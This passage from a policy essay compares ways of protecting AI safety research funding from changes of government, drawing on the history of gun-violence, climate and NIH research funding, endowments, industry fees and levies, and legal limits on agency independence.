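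*Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016) points out that the rider did not prohibit research. But the rider did not explain where research ended and advocacy began, and a study that found a gun in the home to be dangerous could look like an argument for gun control. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues) describes how CDC officials and researchers were both unsure what they could study. It was much safer for officials to fund nothing than to guess wrong and risk another budget cut. By 2012, the CDC's spending on gun research had fallen by 96 percent.

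Presidential support alone could not restore gun violence research. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, Obama told health agencies in January 2013 that they could study gun violence. Over roughly the next three years, NIH funded three studies explicitly about firearm injuries, but Congress kept blocking additional money for the CDC. Betz and colleagues write that only a handful of experienced researchers remained in the field, which made it hard to train new ones. In 2015 Dickey himself urged Congress to fund the research, saying that he had intended to stop advocacy.

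The effect on publications is less clear than the effect on spending. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) uses a large database to measure American papers on the subject as a share of all papers in the relevant disciplines.

| Years | Average annual change in the share |
|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | 17.8% increase |
| 1996–2002 | 3.0% increase (not statistically significant) |
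| 2002–2011 | 8.4% decrease |
| 2011–2018 | 20.4% increase |

The share stopped growing in the year of the rider but did not begin to fall until six years later. It then fell by more than half in nine years. Some delay makes sense, because researchers can keep working on existing grants for a while and papers take time to appear. The recovery is harder to attribute to federal funding, since it began well before Congress restored dedicated money. Foundations paid for some of the work, and mass shootings probably drew researchers to the subject. Chien and colleagues included only papers with a gun-related keyword in the title, and they did not test how much of the change federal funding caused.

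### The money restored in 2020

In 2018 Congress kept Dickey's rider but stated in an accompanying report that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. Two years later, in the fiscal 2020 agreement, it gave $12.5 million each to the CDC and NIH and recommended a broad approach that included suicide and crime prevention, according to Good Morning America. The rider was still in force, so a clear instruction and funding were apparently enough to overcome most of the officials' caution.

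The new federal funding for gun violence research was small. The Trace (2024) cites research from 2017 suggesting that the subject would get more than $100 million a year if the government funded it like other public health problems. Even so, researchers registered or published about 90 percent more clinical trials and papers in 2020–2022 than in the previous three years, according to ABC 17 News' *As guns rise to leading cause of death among US children*. About half of that work had no funding, so the new federal money can explain only part of the increase.

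The dedicated money may have encouraged agencies to spend more from their general budgets. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) covers grants from five federal agencies for 2020–2022. The grants in its table add up to about $53.7 million a year, though the text gives the total as $536,600, apparently because of a units error. NIH alone spent $33.5 million a year, well over twice its dedicated $12.5 million. The study used a broad definition of gun research, and many of the papers it counted must have come from earlier grants, so it cannot show what each new dollar produced.

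Congress has kept the funding at $25 million since then, and inflation has reduced its value by about a fifth. The administration proposed eliminating the CDC's firearm program in its fiscal 2026 request, according to ASTHO's *White House Releases Additional FY26 Budget Materials*. Congress refused, but the CDC's violence prevention division had already lost about three-quarters of its staff in 2025, according to an estimate in CALÓ News. For fiscal 2027, a House committee has approved a bill that would end the funding, according to *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026) by GIFFORDS, a campaign group that opposes the cut.

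Congress also tried to make it harder for the CDC to ignore its instructions. Legis1 reports that the fiscal 2026 law made the funding tables for more than 160 CDC programs legally binding, whereas earlier tables had only accompanied the law. The 5 percent limit on cuts to NSF directorates was not legally binding.

Like gun research, AI safety research depends on a small number of specialists and is exposed to vague rules. Under its 2025 standard, NSF judges misinformation research by whether somebody could use the findings to restrict speech, which gives researchers the same reason for caution as Dickey's rider did. The main difference is who opposes the research. Congress restricted gun research, so a new president could do little to help. Congress has been friendlier to AI safety research than the White House has, and a new president could reverse most of the damage, except for the loss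 of experienced staff.

### Climate research in Trump's two terms

In his first budget request, for fiscal 2018, Trump proposed cutting the Environmental Protection Agency's budget by 31 percent, closing ARPA-E (the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research) and cancelling several NASA missions that observe the Earth. Congress refused most of these cuts. ARPA-E's budget rose from $306 million in 2017 to $425 million in 2020, although Trump proposed closing the agency every year. NASA later launched two of the missions he had wanted to cancel, one to measure carbon dioxide and one to study the oceans and atmosphere.

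The administration also tried to withhold money during Trump's first term, but it gave way more easily. In December 2017 GAO found that the Department of Energy had illegally held back $91 million from ARPA-E because Trump had proposed closing the agency. The department released the money.

In 2025 the administration began cutting climate research before Congress had voted on its budget:

- February: the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which does much of the government's climate research, dismissed hundreds of recently hired or promoted employees.
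- April: the administration dismissed nearly 400 authors of the next National Climate Assessment, a report required by a 1990 law.
- May: NOAA stopped updating its database of weather disasters that cost $1 billion or more.
- July: EPA announced that it would close its research office.
- December: Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which NSF funds.

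Congress again protected much of the money. Trump had asked it to abolish NOAA's research office, but the spending law he signed in January 2026 kept the office funded. Requests and appropriations followed much the same pattern in both terms, but comparing them misses some of the losses in the second. An appropriation does not bring back a scientist who has taken another job or recover measurements that an observatory missed. Outsiders can continue some of the work that the government drops. Climate Central, a nonprofit group, revived the disaster database in October 2025 with the scientist who had run it at NOAA. A nonprofit would find it much harder to replace a satellite or a national laboratory.

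Climate research and AI safety research can both produce evidence for regulating powerful companies, so a government opposed to regulation has reason to be wary of both. AI safety has more political support at present, because the Trump administration wants AI models tested for security threats but has cut climate research at several agencies. Climate research is better protected, however, since it is spread over many agencies and supported by decades of legislation. Officials could damage the government's AI testing about as badly by making a few decisions about one center, as they showed when they stopped its public reports.

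### Interrupted grants

A government can harm research by making funding unreliable, even if it eventually pays the full amount. The best evidence comes from NIH's standard research grant, the R01, which usually lasts four or five years and can be renewed. In about a fifth of successful renewals, the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old money ran out. Half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days.

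Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax and census records to track the people in these laboratories. They compared staff whose laboratory had a gap with staff whose laboratory did not, before and after the renewal date. In laboratories with only one R01, a gap raised by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent, the chance that a person would have no recorded job in the United States. Roughly half of these people had left the country, and most published less or stopped publishing. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20 percent less than their counterparts in laboratories without a gap.

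Funding gaps hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers most and had no measurable effect on professors' employment. They also had no measurable effect on staff in laboratories with more than one R01, because the professor could pay staff from another grant. In an earlier study, *Science, Interrupted*, Tham found that laboratories with a funding gap cut spending by more than 90 percent at the lowest point, mostly by paying staff less or letting them go.

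The comparison is fairly convincing. Single-grant laboratories with gaps had published somewhat more beforehand than those without, so they do not seem to have been weaker. But rejected first applications cause some of the delays, and Tham and colleagues adjusted for the number of resubmissions but could not measure quality directly. The earnings result covers only people who stayed employed in the United States every year afterward. The study also leaves out grants that NIH never renewed, so it probably understates the effect of a government ending a grant for good.

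A university AI safety group that depends on one NSF grant is in much the same position as a laboratory with one R01. Its students may find new jobs more easily than biologists do, since AI companies pay well for their skills. That would reduce the harm to their careers, but the public would still lose independent researchers, perhaps more of them than in biology. A three-month suspension of a grant could be enough to make them leave. Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps longer than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that people start leaving early.

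The 2025 terminations at NIH also fell disproportionately on early-career researchers, as well as on women, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026). Oliveira and colleagues (2026) count 2,291 grants that the agency ended between February and August, taking back $2.45 billion. It is too early to know how many of those who lost grants will leave research.

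### The NIH budget doubling

A large increase can also cause harm if it stops suddenly. NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, under Clinton and then Bush, and then stayed almost flat while prices rose. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) note in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the increase's original supporters in Congress had wanted to spread it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five.

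*Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article by two economists in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains how rapid budget growth can lead to a shortage of grants. When budgets grow quickly, professors take on more graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who need their own grants several years later, when the growth may have stopped. Between 2003 and 2006, NIH cut the number of new awards by 20 percent, yet applications kept rising because scientists who feared rejection applied more often. By 2007, inflation had reduced the budget's value by 6.6 percent from its 2004 peak, and the drop was larger when measured with an index of research costs.

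The extra money seems to have produced less research than its supporters hoped. The number of American biomedical papers kept rising at about its earlier pace and did not speed up as one might expect when a budget doubles. But Freeman and Van Reenen had no similar agency with a steadier budget for comparison, and they concede that it is hard to tell whether slower budget growth would have produced more research. They also note that young scientists' wait for a first major grant had been growing since well before the doubling.

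When the doubling of the NIH budget ended, young scientists were left competing for too few grants, even though Bush had completed the increase himself and no hostile government had taken over. Britain could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if AISI's extra £120 million lasts only two years.

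## Funding structures proposed to outlast elections

NIH laboratories lost junior staff when their grants were interrupted, even when the money eventually arrived, so a small field may benefit more from a modest sum that lasts than from a large one that might not. Supporters of AI safety research have several ways to lengthen a government's commitment or find money outside the annual budget. All of these arrangements can be undone later, but they differ in who can undo them and how much effort that takes.

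### Multi-year and advance appropriations

Congress can give an agency several years to spend its money, or set no deadline. It can also make an advance appropriation, which provides money a year or more before the agency may use it. Veterans' hospitals get most of their funding this way, a year ahead. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have let the US center keep any money Congress gave it until the money was spent.

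Money without an expiry date is safe from a pocket rescission. But an administration that dislikes a program could leave that money unspent indefinitely, whereas NSF has only two years to commit the research money it held back in 2026.

Advance appropriations have failed to protect at least one organization that relied on them. For decades, Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead to protect broadcasters from political pressure. In the Rescissions Act of July 2025, Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years, and the corporation began to close. Opponents in the Senate could not filibuster the bill because the 1974 impoundment law exempts rescission bills.

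Neither arrangement costs more in total than annual funding. But Congress usually limits advance appropriations to a short list of programs, and a center with $10 million a year would have trouble getting onto it.

### Ten-year research budgets in Britain

Starmer's government introduced ten-year budgets for selected research bodies, including the National Quantum Computing Centre. AISI is not one of them, and its planned budget stops in 2030.

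A ten-year budget is a promise by ministers, and the next chancellor can change it without passing a law. The promise mainly helps a laboratory recruit staff and sign long leases, which make the laboratory more expensive to close.

Setting a budget for ten years can also fix it at the wrong level. If AISI received £60 million a year for ten years and prices rose by 3 percent a year, the last payment would be worth about £45 million in today's money. AISI would also have found it harder to argue for the extra £120 million it won in October 2026 if the Treasury could have replied that its budget was settled until 2036.

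### What an endowment would cost

An endowment removes the annual funding decision. The government hands over a large sum once, and the recipient invests it and spends a small share each year. Britain did this in 1998 with NESTA, a body that supports innovation, which received £250 million from the National Lottery. In 2012 a new government turned NESTA into an independent charity, which kept the endowment.

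The endowment needed equals the annual budget divided by the share spent each year. If 4 percent is spent each year, a budget of $10 million, about what Congress allows the US center, requires an endowment of $250 million. The $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks the center needs would require $2.5 billion, more than NIST's entire 2026 appropriation. The table compares those sums with what AI developers would have to pay to raise the same amounts.

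| Source of money | To raise $10 million a year | To raise $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment spending 4% a year | $250 million, once | $2.5 billion, once |
| Equal fees from five developers | $2 million each, every year | $20 million each, every year |
| Fee per evaluation, at 23 evaluations a year | About $430,000 | About $4.3 million |
| Levy on $16.7 billion of AI spending a year | 0.06% | 0.6% |

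Five companies have testing agreements with the center. The center completed more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months after the first agreements, or about 23 a year, though some were of Chinese models whose developers would presumably not pay. The levy figure is based on the top tier of developers in the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Five such companies would together spend at least $16.7 billion a year.

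Comparing the endowment with the fees slightly overstates its cost, because the government would still own the asset or would have given it to a body doing public work. If the government borrowed the $2.5 billion at 4 percent, it would pay $100 million a year in interest, the same amount it would have paid to fund the center directly. The endowment would therefore save taxpayers nothing, and its only benefit would be to protect the center's funding from changes of government.

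An endowment is vulnerable to inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, its investments have to earn about 7 percent to support 4 percent spending without shrinking in real terms. An endowment held in government bonds that earned only 4 percent could keep paying $10 million a year, but after 20 years each payment would buy what $5.5 million buys today.

A government also has to give up all control of the money. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to take back $20 billion that the Biden administration had placed in bank accounts for nonprofit climate lenders. The bank froze the accounts while the lenders sued. An endowment created in the last months of a presidency would be at risk of the same treatment.

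### Fees paid by tested companies

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, has proposed funding a US AI safety institute with fees from the companies it regulates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies such fees since 1992. In fiscal 2026, the fee for reviewing a new drug with clinical data was about $4.7 million. If the institute's fees had to raise $100 million, a single AI evaluation would cost close to the same amount as that review.

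The draft Great American AI Act contained a detailed version of this idea. It would have let the center's director charge large developers, and the private organizations licensed to audit them, up to the center's costs. The money would have gone into a separate Treasury account that the director could spend without an appropriation, on research into the risks of advanced AI as well as on tests. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets the threshold for a large developer at more than $500 million in revenue.

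This would have freed the center from appropriators, who control FDA's fees more closely. Congress has to renew FDA's drug fees every five years, and the agency may collect them only while Congress keeps its own contribution above a floor that rises with inflation. The floor stops Congress from using the fees to replace public money. The AI draft had no such floor, so appropriators could have cut a dollar of public funding for each dollar of fees.

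The draft's fee power would also have been short-lived, because the section creating the center was to expire three years after it became law. If Congress had passed it in late 2026, the center's independent income would have ended in late 2029, during the next president's first year.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the version of the bill introduced in July 2026 authorized no money and kept only a narrow power to charge fees related to developers' disclosure statements. That version also dropped the authority to pay technical experts more than the federal scale and gave the work to a new under secretary instead of the center. By then the center had lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety.

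The obvious danger with fees is regulatory capture. FDA and the drug industry negotiate the fee program's terms before each renewal, so companies can regularly press for what they want, usually faster reviews. The Trump administration has wanted companies to pay the full cost of reviews. Drug companies could afford it, but Pink Sheet's *100% User Fees* reports that industry officials worried about how it would look.

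The problem would be worse in AI because there are few companies to charge. If five companies paid equal fees and one stopped building advanced models or moved that work abroad, the center would lose a fifth of its fees, and each company would know this when it complained about a test.

Developers could instead pay private testers directly. Ball (2025) proposed that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers, who would volunteer in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke a private tester's license if models the tester had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the tester had warned the developer. Congress's auditor would also report every year on whether the testers were independent of the AI industry, according to *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office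 of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

These precautions are sensible, but a company that chooses its own tester can still choose a different one next year, which it cannot do if it pays a government fee instead. Fees paid to a public body therefore probably carry less risk of capture than direct payments to auditors, even though the same companies pay both.

Fees also arrive too late to pay for setting up a testing body. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a critique of a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI, notes that the measurement methods and the organizations to apply them mostly do not exist yet.

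A hostile official can also refuse an agency's income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its budget from the Federal Reserve without an annual appropriation. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the bureau's new acting head, requested no money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. Under the AI draft, the center's director "may" collect fees, so a new director could have set them at zero.

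### Levies on AI developers or computing

Unlike a fee, which is supposed to cover the cost of a service, a levy is a tax, so it can raise more than the cost of testing and pay for university research. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from their models. He had displaced workers in mind, not safety research, but a levy of well under 1 percent would cover every AI safety budget discussed so far.

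Britain already uses a levy to fund research in another industry. Since April 2025, gambling companies have had to pay up to 1.1 percent of what they keep from customers' bets. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year and set aside a fifth for research, which UKRI manages. Gambling companies had previously made voluntary donations, and critics doubted that researchers who relied on that money could be independent. Nvidia's pledge of computing for British AI safety research raises the same doubt.

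The tax base is hard to choose. A levy on computing would fall on universities unless the law exempted them, and would bring in less money as developers learned to train models more efficiently. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds show how a levy could shrink without anyone repealing it. The under secretary could raise the thresholds, which would remove companies from the list, but could not lower them to add more.

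Legislatures also let levies lapse. Congress taxed oil and chemical companies to fund the cleanup of toxic waste sites, let the taxes expire in 1995 and did not restore them for more than 25 years. The companies that paid a levy for AI safety would keep opposing it, and only a few hundred researchers would benefit.

### Foundations attached to agencies

Congress has created nonprofit foundations that raise private money for NIH, the CDC and the Department of Energy. The EPIC Act, a bipartisan 2024 bill, would have created one for NIST called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology. Such a foundation needs little public money to start. It can pay for fellowships, equipment or prizes, and it can move faster than an agency that has to follow federal hiring and purchasing rules.

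A president would find it hard to cut money that a foundation has raised privately, but could still order the agency not to work with the foundation. For instance, a NIST foundation could pay a specialist to study deceptive models, but the specialist would be of limited use without access to the center's staff and the models they test.

Donors can also influence what the agency studies. In 2018 NIH stopped a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after finding that its staff had sought money from alcohol companies, which had promised most of the funding through NIH's foundation. A NIST foundation would naturally turn to AI companies and to donors who made their money from them. It would need a rule against accepting money for tests of a donor's products.

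### Research centers run by contractors

The US government owns or sponsors several dozen research centers that universities, companies or nonprofits run under long agreements. They include most of the national laboratories, and they can usually pay scientists more than the civil service does. NIST already has one for cybersecurity, which the nonprofit MITRE operates. An AI center of this kind could keep the same scientists through a change of president, because the contractor would employ them.

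The Great American AI Act would have used the national laboratories for AI testing without creating a new center. Trahan's office says that the laboratories would have charged for their help unless the commerce secretary waived the payment. The testing would therefore still have depended on the Commerce Department's budget.

Contractor-run research centers operate under agreements that normally last up to five years, and the sponsoring agency decides whether to renew them. The Trump administration plans to break up one such center, the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration had chosen to run a national semiconductor research center. A contractor with one government customer also has little reason to publish findings that embarrass that customer.

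### California's bonds and public computing

A state can keep paying for research when the federal government stops, as California did with its stem cell institute. In November 2026, California voters approved Proposition 38, an $8.4 billion bond for immune system research, by 54 percent to 46. Supporters said it would keep research going despite Trump's cuts (Zinshteyn, 2026, *Voters approve Prop. 38, a billionaire-backed measure for health research*).

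The bond will cost about $12 billion with interest, or $1.43 for every dollar of research. The state will repay $500 million to $600 million a year for about 20 years, whether or not the research succeeds.

Proposition 38 also shows how a private interest can shape a ballot measure. Half the money must go to one research institute that meets certain conditions, and Zinshteyn reports that only the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy meets them. Its main funder, the billionaire Gary Michelson, wrote the measure and gave by far the most to the campaign for it. California's lawmakers generally cannot rewrite a voter initiative on their own. This protects the research from the next governor, but it also makes Michelson's terms hard to change.

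A second bond, under California's Senate Bill 895, is more promising for AI researchers. UC Irvine's *SB 895* lists emerging technologies among the bill's subjects, along with health, wildfires and climate. The bill began at $23 billion, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?*. The state Senate passed a $12 billion version for the November 2026 ballot, according to *Senate Passes Science Bond by Senator Wiener*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed is worth $7.5 billion, and voters will not decide on it until March 2028. One percent of that would be $75 million, a large sum for AI safety, but nothing in the published summary reserves any of the bond for AI safety.

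The California Senate Committee on Health's *California Science and Health Research Bond Act* (2026) analyzes an early version of the act, in which a new state foundation would award the bond money and a council would choose the projects. The Legislature also had to appropriate the money before the foundation could spend it in that version, according to LegiList's *California Science and Health Research Bond Act*. If the final law keeps this requirement, the Legislature would still decide each year whether to release the money, even after voters approved the bond.

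California's public computing plan has the same weakness. A 2025 state law on advanced AI provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a computing cluster for research on safe and equitable AI, but that part of the law takes effect only if the Legislature funds it. New York's Empire AI program, which gives universities shared computers, is further along, with more than $400 million from the state, the universities and private donors.

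### Money pooled between governments and donors

AISI started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It also funds researchers outside Britain, so an American scientist whose NSF grant ends could apply.

Pooling money from several governments helps a fund survive elections because countries vote at different times. Suppose that two governments each have a one-in-four chance of withdrawing over a decade, and that they decide independently. The chance of losing both is one in 16, but the chance of losing at least one is seven in 16. Compared with a fund that depends on one government, the pooled fund would lose a contributor more often but lose all its funding less often. Governments that follow Washington's lead on AI would not decide independently,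 so pooling would protect the fund less than this calculation implies.

The European Union's Horizon Europe program is the largest example. No national election can reopen its seven-year budget, although member governments negotiate the next one. Britain was outside the program for three years after Brexit, and its researchers had to rely on replacement grants from their own government until it rejoined in 2024.

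Companies and charities can leave a funding pool more easily than governments can, and they can ask for influence as a condition of staying. Anthropic's contribution is awkward because AISI tests Anthropic's models, even if the company has no say over those tests.

### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Secure funding does little good if the president can dismiss whoever controls it. For most of the last century, Congress protected the heads of some agencies by letting presidents remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (Supreme Court of the United States, 2026), decided on June 29, the justices struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

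The vote was 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise that power must answer to the president. The FTC exercises that power when it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in court. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

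The Court left some exceptions open. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors by 5–4, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The majority relied on the history of central banking, which an AI agency could not claim. A more useful exception concerns bodies with no executive power. Sidley Austin's *The End of the Independent Agency* suggests it probably covers boards that only investigate and publish reports, such as the one that examines chemical accidents.

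A board that tested AI models and published the results might therefore keep its protection, but it would almost certainly lose it if it also licensed auditors, wrote binding rules or ordered a company to withdraw a model. This is a problem for supporters of the current bills, because the more power Congress gives a testing body over AI companies, the less it can protect that body from the president. Congress could split the work, so that a protected board tests models and publishes the results while the Commerce Department issues orders. The board would still need companies' consent, or an order from the department, to see their models.

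Congress can also require the Senate to confirm an official, set procedures that an agency must follow, or forbid a board to act without a minimum number of members or votes from both parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require its under secretary to seek public comment before issuing rules, as agencies normally do, but the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation.

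Some of these tools could backfire. A president could silence a testing board by dismissing most of its members and leaving too few to meet, much as Trump emptied the National Science Board. Requiring votes from both parties would let either party block publication of an unwelcome result.

The law is less clear for lower-ranking officials and staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss officials appointed by a department head, or what the ruling means for ordinary civil servants. The director of the US center is appointed within the Commerce Department, so a secretary who shares the president's views can already dismiss the director.

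Roberts described private organizations chartered by Congress, such as Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts, as outside the president's control. Being created by statute does not by itself give them executive power. A NIST foundation with a private board would probably belong to this group. It could pay for research through several presidencies, but it could not require a company to hand over a model.

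## Whether elected politicians should control AI safety funding

Any arrangement that protects research funding from the next government also takes decisions away from elected politicians. Americans debated this tradeoff in the 1940s, when they were designing the National Science Foundation, and later debates have added little to the basic positions. AI safety research complicates those positions because some of its findings concern the government's own decisions and the companies it favors.

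### Bush, Kilgore and Truman's veto

During the Second World War, Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, proposed a federal science agency that would answer to political authority and spread its grants around the country. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Changed Partnership*, he wanted research to serve purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to rural areas. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, also wanted federal support to continue after the war, but under the direction of scientists. According to Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation* (1994), Bush feared political control of research and favored a part-time board, dominated by scientists, that would appoint the agency's director.

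Congress passed a bill along Bush's lines in 1947, but President Harry Truman vetoed it. Under the bill, the president would have appointed 24 part-time board members, who would have chosen nine of themselves as an executive committee, which would normally have appointed the director. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), Truman wrote that the agency would be "divorced from control by the people". He added that most board members would work for institutions eligible for the agency's grants, which would cause suspicion however honest they were. He thought full-time officials should make the decisions with advice from scientists.

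The law Truman signed in May 1950 let the president appoint both the director and the board. Truman said it met his objections (Truman Library, 1950). Bush also got much of what he wanted, above all federal grants for basic research at universities, and AEI's *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past* notes that people often call him the winner.

In the 1940s, liberal and left-leaning scientists wanted presidential control of NSF because they thought its goals should be decided democratically, according to the historian Jessica Wang, quoted in JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*. Today the loudest objections to presidential control come from Democrats. People who support a funding rule because of who is president now will probably regret it later.

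### The case for insulation

The argument for protecting AI safety research from elected politicians runs roughly as follows:

1. Useful research often takes longer than one term of government.
2. Some findings will embarrass the government or companies it favors.
3. Replacing a team that has broken up costs more than the government saves by interrupting its work.
4. Politicians should therefore not choose individual projects or end them early.

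One argument against political control is that research takes longer than one term of office. Vannevar Bush relied on this argument, and wanted the new agency to be able to commit money for five years or longer. But submarines and highways also take longer than one term, and elected politicians still control spending on them. The argument is weaker still for AI because research plans go out of date so quickly. ARIA, for example, dropped its machine learning award within two years of planning it. Some AI safety problems do need longer, such as removing hidden backdoors from models.

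The point about embarrassing findings is the most persuasive of the three. It justifies protecting the choice of projects as well as the right to publish, because a government that picks the projects can avoid funding a study that might embarrass it. A reasonable objection is that protected experts have an incentive to find alarming results, since these attract funding. Outsiders can check for exaggeration if the researchers publish their methods, but they may need access to the same models.

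If the loss of research teams were a decisive argument against cutting funding, a government could never end a program that employs skilled people. The evidence also supports only a weaker claim, since most people in NIH-funded laboratories still had jobs in the United States after a grant lapsed. AI safety researchers who leave a university may continue the same work at a company. The argument is strongest for very small specialties such as gun violence research.

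In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) made a broader argument for leaving scientists alone. He compared them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle, who work fastest if everyone can see the whole table and respond to each new piece. If one person directs them all, the group can do no better than that person could. He also thought nobody could steer basic science toward useful results, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bombs exploded, he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC program, and neither could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity.

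This argument is risky for supporters of AI safety funding, because Polanyi regarded any attempt to guide research toward an outside purpose as a diversion from science, and a dedicated safety program is such an attempt. Governments and donors set up these programs because they doubt that researchers left to themselves will do enough safety work. Polanyi also set aside research in government and industrial laboratories, so his argument would not cover AISI or the US center. It applies much better to university research on how neural networks work than to testing models for dangerous abilities.

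### The case for political control

Truman's main point was that someone voters can remove should answer for public money. This is a strong point, but it doesn't settle which elected politicians should be in charge. Truman assumed that accountability ran through the president, but Congress is elected too. When NSF held back research money in 2026, the president's priorities prevailed over those Congress had voted for, and a defender of democratic control could reasonably object to that.

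Voters may also change their minds about what research is for. A Republican writing today would list quite different social purposes from Kilgore's, and neither list would be more scientific. But few people vote on the basis of research grants, so an election result is little evidence of what voters think about any particular research subject.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher tried to define democratic control more carefully in his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He rejected both control by scientists alone and majority rule by uninformed citizens, as Richardson explains in a review of a later book. Kitcher instead imagined a group of citizens who learn the relevant facts, take account of one another's wishes and decide which questions matter most to them. Experts estimate the chances of answering each question, a neutral arbitrator draws up possible research agendas, and the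 citizens vote. Kitcher thought real governments should reach the decisions this procedure would produce, even if they don't follow it.

In *Science's Social Responsibility*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Dale Jamieson doubts that Kitcher's imaginary, well-informed citizens would make the choices Kitcher expects. Kitcher wants to preserve some research with no immediate benefit, but these citizens might vote to abandon particle physics for a war on aging. Keren (2013) argues in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that Kitcher has not justified using this ideal as a standard at all. The ideal is also hard to apply to a real dispute, because an NSF official who cancels misinformation grants and a researcher who loses one can both claim that well-informed citizens would agree with them. It does count against choosing grants with a keyword list, since informed citizens would presumably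 want somebody to read the proposals.

Experts have interests of their own, as Truman saw. Polanyi argued that scientists in neighboring fields check one another, although he admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and can suppress original work. This checking is probably weaker in AI safety, because the field is small and many of its experts have worked for the companies they study or might want to. Jamieson compares the belief that science does most good when left alone to business executives' claim that unregulated profit is the cure for poverty. Scientists could respond with evidence that their system works, but little exists. Douglas (2026) writes that a White House science adviser called for better benchmarks more than 20 years ago, and that very little has since been done to evaluate funding systems by their public benefits.

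A protected program may also keep funding work that no longer matters. Polanyi would have agreed that this is a waste, since he wanted funders to move money out of fields with poor results. Protection does not make this waste inevitable. ARIA's managers cancelled their own award, but they had other projects to spend the money on. Managers whose jobs depend on a single program would find it much harder to do the same.

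### When to delegate to unelected bodies

Economists have considered a similar question about central banks, which set interest rates without asking politicians. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested extending this model to other subjects. He considers whether a decision depends more on technical knowledge or on values, whether it needs a long time horizon, and whether it affects most people in similar ways or benefits particular groups. He says this division between political and technical decisions already works at NIH, because Congress does not usually decide which approaches to cancer are most promising.

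Blinder's democratic conditions were that elected politicians should set the agency's goals and appoint its leaders, the agency should explain its decisions, and Congress should be able to take back the agency's power. NSF's 1950 design meets most of these conditions.

Paul Tucker, another former central banker, thinks Blinder's reasoning would justify handing nearly everything to independent agencies. Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise cannot justify independence, because experts can publish advice and let politicians decide. In his view, the better justification is that governments sometimes cannot keep promises that nearly everyone wants kept. For example, politicians of all parties want low inflation but may be tempted to let prices rise before an election. *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2023) contrasts financial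 stability, a widely shared aim, with environmental policy, on which the public is divided.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's seven conditions for making an agency independent. Tucker wrote them for central banks and regulators, so applying them to research takes some judgment. The table applies five of them to grants for misinformation research and to the publication of AI model evaluations.

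| Condition | Misinformation grants | Publishing model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is specific | Weak: people disagree about what counts as misinformation | Strong: a law could set a deadline for publishing each evaluation |
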